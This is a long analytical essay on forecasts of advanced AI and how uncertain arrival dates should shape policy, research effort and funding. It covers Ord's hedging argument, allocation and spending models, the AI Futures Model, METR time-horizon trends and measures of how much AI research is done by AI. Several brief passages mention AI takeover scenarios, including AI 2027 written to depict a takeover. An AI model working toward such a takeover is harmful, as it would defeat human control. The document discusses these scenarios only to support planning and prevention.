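Ord expects many government ministers to take "nobody knows" as permission to believe whichever date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who is told that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as usual because the experts also consider it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

Ord developed the example of a town near a volcano for Wiblin. If some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more, the town needs an evacuation plan, because a year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava. It should also start on the earthworks, so that it doesn't waste the extra time if the eruption comes later.

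The other mistake is to wait for experts to agree on a date. Ord doubts they will agree in time, so he regards waiting as choosing the bluntest and least effective measures.

### Hedging early and building for later

Ord divides Kokotajlo's probability distribution for the arrival of advanced AI into US presidential terms. The distribution draws on a model of how AI speeds up its own development. Under this distribution, advanced AI is most likely to arrive during the next term, but a plan that assumes this has a 65% chance of being wrong.

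Society is least prepared for the earliest dates, so Ord recommends hedging by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for early arrival than its probability alone would justify. He thinks governments do far too little of this. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk may do too much, to the point of betting on early arrival, though he admits that he doesn't know everything they are working on. One commenter on the essay disagreed because a lot of these people's research would help only if there were time to finish it.

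If transformative AI arrives in 2028, Ord expects the same president, much the same leading companies and much the same technology. By 2035, a bubble may have burst and wiped out today's leading companies. American export controls may have backfired by giving China thirteen years to build its own chip industry, and double-digit unemployment may have made voters much more supportive of regulation. People who warned about AI may have lost credibility after so many years without a transformation. Ord therefore advises against tailoring plans closely to present conditions, or giving up principles to please whoever now runs the government or the leading companies. One example from the interview is a European alternative to American AI, which would be pointless if transformative AI were two years away but might be the most important project of all if it were ten years away.

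If transformative AI arrives later, slow projects also have time to produce results. Ord's examples include new research fields, organisations, books, doctorates and careers inside government. In 2009 he and Will MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 people have since joined. He estimates that a new book takes about five years to have much effect. He puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so the risk of the book being too late reduces its expected value by only 20%.

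More generally, suppose a project pays off after T years and would then do m times as much good as the best quick alternative. If it is worthless once AI has arrived, and F(T) is the chance of arrival by then, the slow project is better when

m × [1 − F(T)] > 1.

For Ord's book, m has to exceed 1.25. Someone who trusts Kokotajlo's forecast of even odds that advanced AI arrives by 2030 would need an m of about 2. Ord acknowledges that quick work is also more valuable while few people are doing it. If that makes it three times as valuable, the threshold triples, and his book would have to do almost four times as much good as the alternative. He still guesses that people whose best option takes five to ten years should stick with it about half the time. But his examples are all successes. Most books and new organisations achieve little, and m has to be an average that includes them.

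### Dividing effort between periods

Ord doesn't offer a formula for dividing effort between early and late arrival, but *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) provides the main part of one. When the difficulty of a problem is uncertain by several orders of magnitude, each doubling of effort adds roughly the same chance of solving it. Returns are then logarithmic, so the value of an extra unit of effort is proportional to 1/x when x units are already committed.

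Let pᵢ be the probability that AI arrives in period i, xᵢ the effort aimed at that period, and Lᵢ its leverage, meaning how much a given percentage increase in that effort would help if AI did arrive then. A planner with a fixed total wants the largest possible value of

Σ pᵢ Lᵢ ln xᵢ.

At the best split, moving a unit of effort between periods gains nothing, so pᵢLᵢ/xᵢ is the same for every period. Each period's share is then pᵢLᵢ divided by the sum of these products. The table applies this rule to Kokotajlo's probabilities with invented leverages. Its last column uses the same leverages with Ord's forecast, which gives the four periods probabilities of roughly 10%, 18%, 16% and 56% if the probability is spread evenly between the points he states.

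| AI arrives | Kokotajlo's probability | Leverage (invented) | Product | Share of effort | Share on Ord's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current term | 28% | 2 | 0.56 | 48% | 24% |
| Next term | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 30% | 22% |
| Term after that | 13% | 1 | 0.13 | 11% | 20% |
| Later | 24% | 0.5 | 0.12 | 10% | 34% |

Every period gets some effort because the first few units are so valuable. Hedging accounts for the difference between 28% and 48%. The choice of forecaster matters about as much as the leverages, though Ord's milestone is also somewhat harder to reach than Kokotajlo's.

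People often assign high leverage to early work because few others do it, but this counts the same advantage twice if xᵢ includes everyone's present and future effort, since the formula then already allows for crowding. Suppose all four leverages are 1, a group has 100 units to allocate, and other people will eventually add nothing for the current term, 10 units for the next, 20 for the one after and 40 for later dates. The total of 170 units should be divided in proportion to Kokotajlo's probabilities, so the group should put about 97 of its own units into the current term and the next, and only 3 into everything later. Neglect alone tilts the group's allocation toward early dates much more strongly than in the table.

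To estimate the size of this effect, Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving in 20 to 70 years. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the later one, that today's work was 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the later scenario would receive ten times the total resources. Multiplying these figures gives 3.3, so by these estimates an extra unit of work on the early scenario was worth about three times as much as one on the later scenario.

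He then tried the opposite assumption, that work done now attracts a proportional increase in later work, as when a few researchers start a field. Under this assumption, the result depends on past work and not on future resources. The later problem had received three times as much past work, which gives 0.22 × 3 = 0.66, so work on the later problem was about 1.5 times as valuable as work on the earlier one. The contributors disagreed so much that replacing the medians with one person's numbers could reverse the result. The exercise is good evidence that both periods deserve attention, but it provides little support for any particular split between them.

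### Work that helps at more than one date

The formula assigns each unit of effort to a single period, but a testing organisation founded this year could still be useful in 2040. When effort is split optimally, an extra unit is worth the same in every period, so a project that works fully in one period and half as well in the other three is worth 2.5 units of effort that help in only one period. Differences in how well work carries over can therefore matter more than differences in leverage.

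Some readers of Ord's essay thought that this favours planning for early arrival, because work aimed at early arrival usually transfers well if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival seldom helps if AI comes early. Developing a method for monitoring today's models, for example, trains researchers and establishes habits that outlast the models. A plan for the politics of 2040 would not help if AI arrived in 2028, and may not suit 2040 either. Another reader replied that planning for early arrival can do lasting damage, because AI companies justify pushing the technology forward by arguing that it is coming soon anyway and that responsible developers should be at the front.

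Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, agrees that early work builds a community that can turn to other problems later, but points out that postponing work with distant benefits can have drawbacks. For example, an AI safety community in China would take many years to develop, and China's attitude is more likely to matter if advanced AI arrives later. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, also sorts the options by timeline. Policy work inside AI companies can matter on very short timelines and US government policy on nearly all timelines, while building careers and growing the field suit medium and long timelines.

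The research note also shows that leverage depends on what someone is trying to achieve. Preventing an AI takeover is worth more if the future would otherwise go well. The note's two contributors separately guessed how well it would go if companies fully automated AI research by 2027, 2035 or 2045. Both rated 2035 highest, 29% above 2027 in one set of guesses and 54% in the other, mainly because a rapid transition in 2027 seemed more likely to concentrate power among very few people. Someone who works on preventing takeover should therefore favour 2027 only if they could reduce the risk by 30% to 50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one. The note suggests that experienced researchers probably could and that funders probably could not, since it is hard to spend billions well in a year or two. People who want to improve the future in other ways should lean towards 2045, when humanity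 is more likely to have avoided a takeover. The contributors say they could have ranked 2027 highest if they had made the estimates on a different day, so these rankings are best used to suggest questions to ask about a project.

### Weighting dates by decisions

Multiplier's *Timelines to what?*, which proposes forecasting when important decisions will be made instead of when AI will arrive, also works through a career choice. Greenblatt roughly estimates that 15% of those decisions will be made before 2029, 25% in 2029 to 2032, 20% in 2033 to 2036, and 40% after that. The essay applies these estimates to someone deciding whether to spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40% more effective each year until 2036.

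With a single date, the end of 2033, the choice is a tie, because seven years of ordinary work achieve as much as five years at 1.4 times the effect. Under Greenblatt's shares, a student who takes the degree gives up the 15% before 2029 but gains 40% of the 45% between 2029 and 2036, or 18%, so the degree is the better choice. Multiplier then weights the years before 2029 three times as heavily as 2029 to 2036, and the years after 2036 a third as heavily, because early work is more neglected and easier to target. This raises the share before 2029 to 44% and leaves 43% for 2029 to 2036. Taking the degree would now mean giving up 44% to gain about 17%, so the student should start work at once.

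The essay acknowledges that the threefold weight may be totally wrong, since it comes from a survey on a slightly different question. But the degree isn't worthwhile if early work is more than 1.2 times as valuable as later work, so the student only has to believe in a modest advantage to decide against it. Even a threefold weight would not rule out a project that could make someone ten times as effective.

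### Whether new forecasts should change plans

Holly Elmore, who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* (Elmore, 2025) that people pay far too much attention to timelines. In her view, the danger has been clearly too high and too close for at least two years, and most timeline updates are irrelevant to anyone with a strong plan. She thinks a plan that every small update would upset is probably too fragile to be worth pursuing. She proposes an indefinite pause on developing frontier models, which is meant to make sense whether advanced AI is five years away or fifteen.

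*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* suggests a way to test such a claim, by asking how much better a plan based on a new forecast does than one based on the old forecast, supposing that the new one is right. With logarithmic returns the answer is simple. If w stands for the right shares of effort and x for the shares actually used, the mistake is as costly as keeping the right shares but shrinking the budget to a fraction

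exp[−Σ wᵢ ln(wᵢ/xᵢ)]

of its size. Suppose Kokotajlo moved three percentage points out of the current term, one to the term after next and two to later dates. Planners who ignored the update would lose the equivalent of 0.3% of their budget. If they used Kokotajlo's forecast when Ord's was right, they would lose 24%.

Elmore is therefore right about most of the updates that people argue over, at least for a whole field dividing its effort. Individual choices are more often all-or-nothing, so a small update can decide whether someone pursues a degree. But an update that small can only change the choice when the options are nearly equal in value, so little is lost if the choice is wrong.

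Large differences in when advanced AI arrives do change which plans are good, as several commenters told Elmore. For example, a campaign should cultivate different politicians depending on whether the current US administration will make the main decisions. One commenter asked whether even a pause campaign depends on timing, since an early one might use up support that would be more valuable once AI began to improve extremely fast. Elmore answered that nobody can time a campaign that precisely, and that the public needs years to get used to the idea of a pause. If she is right, people should begin a pause campaign early under almost any forecast.

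### Policies that pay off only if AI comes soon

Some policies are good under one forecast and harmful under another. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried about such policies in *Import AI 405* (2025). Until then he had recommended only what he called "no regret" actions, such as building up independent testing of AI, monitoring its economic effects and securing the leading developers. These would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030, 2035 or 2040. But he feared that powerful AI might arrive by the end of 2026 or in 2027, and that these actions would then almost certainly not be enough.

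His stronger options were security strict enough to make laboratory staff miserable, compulsory testing before release, and vivid public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI. If AI came late, the security and testing rules would have slowed progress and provoked a backlash, and the demonstrations might have left the public deaf to later warnings. Clark offered no rule for choosing. One follows from expected value, if a policy gains G should AI come soon and loses R should it not. With p for the probability that it comes soon, the policy is worthwhile when

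p > R / (G + R).

If the gain would be three times the loss, the threshold is 25%. Kokotajlo's 28% for the current presidential term would justify the policy, but Ord's 10% would not. In cases like this, it is useful to argue about forecasts or to look for a version of the policy with a smaller R, such as a testing law that expires unless legislators renew it.

Anthropic has since endorsed one of the options that Clark feared regretting. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes compulsory third-party testing for the largest models and letting governments block their release. He expects powerful AI within a year or two, but his main reason for the proposal is that the risks have now appeared, above all in the hacking abilities of the company's Claude Mythos Preview model. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody knew what form the dangers would take, so detailed rules would probably have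 missed them. Once a model has a dangerous ability, testing for it is useful even if transformative AI is decades away. The new evidence therefore brings compulsory testing closer to Clark's "no regret" list, although Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules governments adopt.

### When to spend the money

A funder has to decide when to spend as well as which dates to aim at. Money saved now earns a return, but it is no use if AI arrives first. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled a single funder who can buy safety research or influence over AI developers and invests the rest. Influence fades and gets more expensive as competitors arrive. The funder chooses the schedule that maximises

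∫ Q(t) p(t) e^(−dt) dt,

where p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, Q(t) the chance that it goes well given the research and influence built up by then, and d a discount rate of 2% a year for other catastrophes.

Q follows an S-shaped curve, so the first units of effort achieve little, the middle ones a lot and the last ones little again. This undermines the proportional rule, which assumes that the first units are the most valuable. If a funder can't reach the steep part of the curve by an early date, money spent preparing for that date is largely wasted.

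Under the best schedules, the funder spends between about 5% and 35% of its capital a year in the first decade, compared with at most 3% in practice when Cook and Corlouer wrote. With a median arrival of 2030, it should spend about 25% a year if safety is easy and 35% if it is hard. With a median of 2050, it should spend about 15% if safety is easy but 5% if it is hard, because a funder with a hard problem and plenty of time does better by saving until it can afford to reach the steep part of the curve. Saving for late arrival was only occasionally the best choice in the model when AGI was likely to come soon.

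*How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?*, which uses an earlier model, recommends much more patience. The funder in that model invests everything while AGI is very unlikely within the decade, then spends around 3% a year as the median date approaches. Even with an early forecast, the best spending rate never exceeds 5%. The results probably differ partly because this funder also values money left over after AGI arrives, while Cook and Corlouer count only the chance that AGI goes well.

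In a lopsided forecast such as Kokotajlo's, most of the probability lies after the single most likely year of arrival. This makes it less surprising that the heaviest spending in Cook and Corlouer's results always came after that year. A commenter on *The optimal timing of spending on AI safety work* had wondered whether this pattern refuted their model.

The inputs are a bigger weakness. The model has about forty, and Cook says he spent as little as five minutes on some of them. The model largely leaves out safety research funded by others and assumes that spending can't delay AGI. The estimate of available money included $17 billion belonging to Sam Bankman-Fried, more than half of the wealth that Cook and Corlouer attributed to the effective altruism community. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. Patient funders risk losing their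 money before they use it, which is a reason to spend sooner.

The model's most useful result may be the value of advance warning. If funders learned that AGI was six months away and could spend 10% of their money in that time, their discounted chance of success rose by 36%. With a year's notice and 20% of the money, it rose by 56%. Replacing steady spending of 4% a year with the best schedule raised it by between 2% and 39%, depending on the difficulty and the date. To benefit from a warning, funders would need an indicator they trust and projects ready to absorb the money.

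## The AI Futures Model and forecasts from the automation of coding

The AI Futures Model, a simulation that the AI Futures Project released in December 2025, bases its forecasts of advanced AI on how quickly AI takes over the work of building better AI. Unlike a survey median, it therefore gives funders and governments several things to watch so that they can act on an early warning.

The earliest predecessor of the AI Futures Model is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report, written for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra used comparisons with the human brain and evolution to estimate how much computing power it would take to train a transformative AI, and then estimated when someone could afford it. In 2023, Tom Davidson's takeoff model added a feedback loop in which AI that can do part of the research speeds up the rest. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents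 a similar process as a story in which a leading company automates coding early in 2027 and reaches superintelligence by the end of the year.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the story, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, that it was meant to show what an AI takeover would look like, because people often said one might happen but few had worked through the details. The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, up to its ending, then scrapped it and wrote it again. Most steps can be delayed by much more than they can be hurried, so a story built by choosing the most likely next step each time tends to finish before the most likely date for the whole sequence.

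### How the model works

The AI Futures Model follows the leading AI company. It starts from the company's effective compute, which is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. If better algorithms get the same result from half the computing power, effective compute has doubled. Capability rises with the logarithm of effective compute. The model expresses capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In August 2026 the model put the leading score at 161, rising by 15 points a year.

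As AI becomes more capable, the share of the company's coding tasks it can handle rises along an S-shaped curve. The AI Futures Model treats it as unrealistic that people will keep a few important tasks for ever, so it lets the curve run past 100%. The model then combines the work of AI and human engineers. Coding uplift is the ratio of their combined output to what the humans could do alone.

Coding matters because researchers improve AI largely by running experiments, and more coding labour and computing power allow more of them. Research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments, determines how much the company learns from each one, and AI gradually takes over this work too. The discoveries make the software more efficient, though each is harder to find than the last. Once the company trains a new system with them, effective compute rises and the cycle repeats. Earlier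 versions of the model left out this training step. Adding it in August lowered the forecast probability of a very fast takeoff from automated coding to superintelligence.

Growth in computing power and human staff comes from outside the loop, and the AI Futures Model projects that both kinds of growth will slow. This is one reason the late part of each forecast spans decades.

Each author enters their own estimates and then adjusts the results by hand. Lifland moves his dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes and for shortages of training data, which the model does not account for. In August, the model gave a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030, but Brendan Halstead, a newer member of the team, lowered this to 60% because it felt too confident. These adjustments can be large. The model behind *AI 2027* gave December 2028 for a superhuman coder, a slightly harder milestone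 than an Automated Coder, but Lifland's own median was 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth.

### METR's time horizon

The first version of the model used METR's time horizon to define how capable an AI must be to count as an Automated Coder. For each AI system, METR fits a curve relating the system's chance of success on a software task to the time skilled people needed for it. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%. Task length is measured in human time, so an AI with a three-hour horizon may finish in minutes a task that takes a person three hours.

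The horizon has grown exponentially, and its doubling time has shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. To turn this trend into a date, a forecaster has to decide how long the horizon must be before AI could replace a company's software engineers. Lifland's estimate in the December model was about 130 years of human work, while Kokotajlo's was one year by April 2026.

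The table shows how much this matters. It starts from METR's May 2026 result of about three hours at 80% reliability, counts 2,000 working hours as a year, and assumes the first doubling takes four months.

| Horizon required | Every doubling takes four months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37 months | 25 months |
| 130 years | 65 months | 33 months |

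The shrinking doubling times in the last column make the trend superexponential. The AI Futures Model argues that some version of this must be right, because an AI that beats people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, and only a superexponential trend can reach that in finite time. In the table's example, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whatever its length today. The blogger titotal made this insensitivity to the starting horizon a central complaint about the original *AI 2027* timelines model.

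When the AI Futures Project released the new model, one reader, a physicist, objected that an infinite time horizon is impossible for a finite machine and also unnecessary. The physicist argued that a software engineer who spends a quarter of a 40-year career on engineering does ten years of it in total, so an AI with a reliable ten-year horizon would already be superhuman. The reply described a toy model in which AI starts out better than people at quick tasks but gains less from each extra hour. If AI comes to gain as much per hour as people do, people no longer overtake it at any task length. The reply also accepted that an exponential trend with a lower horizon requirement was a reasonable view, and noted that anyone can enter it into the model.

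Another reader noted that METR tested most systems with only basic scaffolding, the software that gives an AI tools and helps it keep track of its work. Better scaffolding might let AI handle much longer projects than its measured horizon suggests. The forecasters thought this was a valid reason to lower the requirement a little, but believed METR's later tests with other scaffolding had reduced the problem.

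The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that the 50% horizon is around 20 times longer on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check than on METR's tasks. Its author had expected it to be four times longer. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon seems to be two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks. The horizon on easily checked tasks is therefore 40 to 60 times longer than on the companies' own work, a difference equal to nearly two years of progress at four months per doubling.

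### Forecasting from coding uplift

By August the forecasters preferred to forecast from coding uplift rather than the time horizon, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder and people disagree about whether the trend is superexponential. Raising the required horizon from one year to 130 years adds seven doublings, or 28 months on the exponential trend, whereas their two estimates of the uplift needed, 20 and 32, lead to dates less than four months apart. However, METR can measure the time horizon more easily than uplift.

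The three-input model in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* comes down to one formula:

months to the milestone = doubling time × log₂[(target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1)].

Subtracting 1 leaves only the part of the speed that AI adds. With Kokotajlo's inputs, that part must grow 19-fold, which takes 5 × log₂(19) months, the 21 months found earlier, and ends in May 2028 if counted from August 2026. If the present uplift is only 1.2, the top of the range that METR found in a study of software developers, the remaining growth is 95-fold and takes 33 months, until May 2029. With an uplift of 2 and a doubling time of three and a half months, the growth takes 15 months, until November 2027.

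The shorter doubling time comes from surveys of Anthropic's staff, whose average estimate of their own uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. The extra speed (uplift minus 1) therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one about every two months. The doubling time was lengthened to three and a half months because the later survey covered Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually far ahead of Anthropic's trend. If staff always exaggerate the extra speed by the same proportion, the doubling time is still right, but the estimate of present uplift is too high. Kokotajlo chose five months partly out of respect for the views of Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

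In the full model, the doubling time shrinks as AI approaches full automation, and faster research brings the next improvement sooner. This helps explain why Kokotajlo's final median in August was November 2027, six months earlier than the formula gives with his figures.

Another forecast of when the Automated Coder will arrive uses revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a guess at its revenue when the Automated Coder arrives implies a level of capability and hence a date. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers. Kokotajlo was struck that his estimates for time horizon, uplift and revenue all led to nearly the same date. He had not calculated the dates beforehand, but he chose all the inputs, and the update acknowledges that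 the forecasters may have unconsciously favoured inputs that confirmed their views. The agreement is therefore only modest evidence that the date is right.

### How the dates moved

The December 2025 model put the full automation of coding about three years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The forecast changed because the authors had rebuilt the model, not because of new data. They now expected AI to speed up research less before it could do all the coding. Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was late 2029, and Lifland's was early 2032. The authors' median had never been 2027. Kokotajlo told one reader that when *AI 2027* came out, his median had been 2028 and Lifland's had been in the early 2030s. Another reader, who took the new forecast as a delay from 2027 to 2031, said that the group had lost some trust because of it.

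Three months later, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the forecasts earlier, with Kokotajlo's median at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030. METR had published a revised measure with a faster trend, and new systems, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, had kept up with it. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland shortened his to four and a half. Kokotajlo also cut the required horizon from three years to one because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At four months per doubling, that cut alone makes his forecast about six months earlier, a sizeable part of the total change. The group also gave some weight to the revenue of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, which reached an annual rate of $2.5 billion nine months after its release.

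A small revision can also come from further thought alone. In the online discussion of *Q1 2026 timelines update* (2026), a commenter first placed his views between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's, then looked more closely at his numbers and found that he was close to Lifland on both main milestones. He said his views were not very stable on reflection.

The August update incorporated uplift and revenue and changed the forecast dates only slightly. An early look at tests by P-Zero Research also persuaded Lifland that AI's research taste was improving faster than he had assumed. The table gives the authors' final forecasts. The last column is a rough calculation that assumes the probability is spread evenly between their stated dates.

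| Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% by | 50% by | 90% by | Chance of arrival during 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 17% |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 20% |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 15% |

The forecasters' medians are more than two years apart, but this hardly matters for some decisions. Suppose a safeguard takes a year to build and must be ready before the Automated Coder arrives. Starting at the end of 2026 instead of a year later helps only if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028. All three forecasters put the probability of that at 15% or more, so under the 10% threshold used earlier, all three should choose the earlier start.

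### Checking *AI 2027* against events

The scenario contained many dated predictions, so comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's pace gave another way to forecast. A pace of 50% means that something took twice as long as in the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found an overall pace of about 65% for the quantities they could measure. With more data, the estimate rose to 75% in July, and the August update gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures they included and how they averaged them.

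The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, while its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than predicted. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the original model, but at only 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

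The speedup of AI research, the measure closest to the model's mechanism, fell furthest behind its forecast. It had moved at only 17% of the predicted pace, mostly because a later estimate of the speedup at the start of the story was lower than the one originally assumed. Anyone who uses this method as an indicator should therefore look at each measure separately, since revenue can grow faster than predicted while research automation lags.

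Political events have diverged more clearly from the scenario. In the scenario, the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects and made computing power a national priority by the middle of 2026, but the authors saw no sign that this had happened. The scenario's six-month gap between the leading American and Chinese systems was roughly right.

The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 if progress ran at 75% of the scenario's speed, and Kokotajlo calculated that it would arrive in early 2028 at 60%. These calculations assume that the pace relative to the scenario stays constant. When Lifland and Kokotajlo allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, a 65% pace moved the scenario's takeoff from between late 2027 and mid-2029 to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

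### The revision of November 2026

The largest change came less than three months after the August update. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this as AI that a company would rather rely on alone than on a team of the best human researchers working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest of the group, gave even odds of this happening before 2029. They also estimate a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every cognitive task before 2028.

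The main cause was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone now makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which would put reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. (Two to the power 0.8 is about 1.7.)

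That conclusion depends heavily on METR's estimate of a doubling, which is uncertain. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' systems are included. With 1.4 and the same 80% share, AI's contribution would be only about 1.3. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is right, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

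A speedup of 1.7 in overall progress means far more than engineers working 1.7 times as fast, as Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains. Progress comes partly from larger training runs and partly from better algorithms. If the two normally contribute equally and only algorithms speed up, algorithmic progress must triple for the total to double. If algorithms normally contribute two-thirds, it must rise two and a half times. Algorithmic progress in turn depends on both labour and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes a simple relationship,

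algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute),

so research labour has to grow by the square of the speedup. For algorithms improving two to three times as fast, that is four to nine times as much labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she puts the labour speedup needed today at perhaps ten, though she regards this figure as very uncertain.

Even with Kokotajlo's August inputs, the AI Futures Model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In the simulations that matched the new figure, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations, such as continuing the trend in how much of its research Anthropic has automated, gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

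Filtering the simulations assumes that the model is sound and that events have followed one of its less likely simulations, but the model may instead be wrong. Suppose someone was 90% confident in the model and thought there was a 40% chance of seeing what METR saw if it was wrong. After the report, their confidence should fall to about 47%. Lifland and colleagues looked for mistakes in the model and reached no firm conclusion, so the February date deserves less weight than the simpler extrapolations.

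Tadepalli (2026) at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* he thinks that the group has moved too far. METR ruled out faster growth in training runs as the explanation for the doubled pace of progress, but not faster growth in the computing power used for experiments. A company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to give them more computing power. By Tadepalli's calculation, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast with no extra help from AI. That would leave a factor of 1.6 to explain, or only 1.13 if the true speedup is 1.4 rather than 2. He also finds the speedups that Anthropic's staff report implausibly high, and sees Google DeepMind's return to the lead as a sign that which company leads does not yet depend on AI's help with research.

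His other main objection is that progress may slow after AI can do AI research. The group treats AI that surpasses experts in every field as the next milestone on the same path, but reaching it may depend on data from outside AI research that are slow to collect. METR's report has no evidence on this, so someone who already expected such a bottleneck has no reason to change their mind.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also separates the two questions. He now expects full automation of AI research considerably sooner than he did, but is only moderately more confident that progress will then accelerate to superintelligence. If progress has doubled through extra labour alone, a shortage of computing power cannot be as strict a limit as some economists thought, though it could still become one later. The distinction affects preparation. Securing an AI company's systems against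 theft is urgent if research automation is near, whereas plans for mass unemployment depend more on how soon AI can do other work.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He argues that people who sharply revised their views should have done so months earlier, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration all along. Like Ord, he wants plans that can cope with such a system arriving in 2027 but do not fail if it arrives later.

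### Using the model to test policies

Since August 2026, the forecasts have been conditional on AI progressing as fast as is technically feasible. Before then, the forecasters had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Their documents implied that they had allowed for possible government restrictions, but some forecasters had explicitly assumed there would be none.

Assuming no slowdown makes the model more useful for evaluating restrictions. If a baseline forecast already includes some chance of a slowdown, using it to evaluate a new restriction counts part of the effect twice. With a baseline that assumes no slowdown, a planner can rerun the simulations with less computing power and treat the difference in dates as the effect of the policy. The model's developers say they can do this because they simulate each training run. A limit on computing power would slow progress by making training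 runs smaller or longer and by reducing the number of experiments. In Cotra's simple relationship, halving the computing power for experiments would cancel out a doubling of research labour.

The uplift formula shows why the timing of a limit matters. Suppose, for illustration, that a limit would double the doubling time from five months to ten. If it were imposed immediately, it would lengthen Kokotajlo's 21 months to 42, adding 21 months. If it were imposed a year later, after 2.4 of the 4.2 doublings, it would add only nine. Nine extra months is enough to finish a safeguard that takes six months to build, but helps little with one that takes three years.

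How much a real limit would lengthen the doubling time depends on what explains Anthropic's recent acceleration, which Tadepalli and the AI Futures Project disagree about. If extra computing power for experiments explains much of it, restricting that computing power should slow progress considerably. If AI labour explains most of it, a company might offset part of the restriction by having AI choose its experiments more carefully. Comparing two runs of the model cancels out errors that shift both dates equally, but not errors about how much computing power matters.

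## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

If the feedback loop in the AI Futures Model is real, the automation of AI research could be the first sign of much faster progress, which is why people watch it. A government that noticed this sign early would have some time to act before much more capable models reached the public.

Outsiders find it hard to tell how much AI research is done by AI, because a company can use a new model for its own research before releasing it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos Preview, and otherwise no change of pace. The unreleased models show a sustained acceleration, and including the latest one raised the estimated pace from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the earlier pace. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research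 centre at Georgetown University, says the public evidence depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the companies.

### Anthropic's figures

The table gives Anthropic's main measurements. The share of research that Claude led comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, and the rest come from its *When AI builds itself*, published earlier that year.

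| Measure | Readings | How Anthropic made it |
|---|---|---|
| Code that Claude wrote | Under 5% or so before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Share of the code merged into the company's codebase |
| Code per engineer | 8 times the 2024 level in spring 2026 | Lines merged per day |
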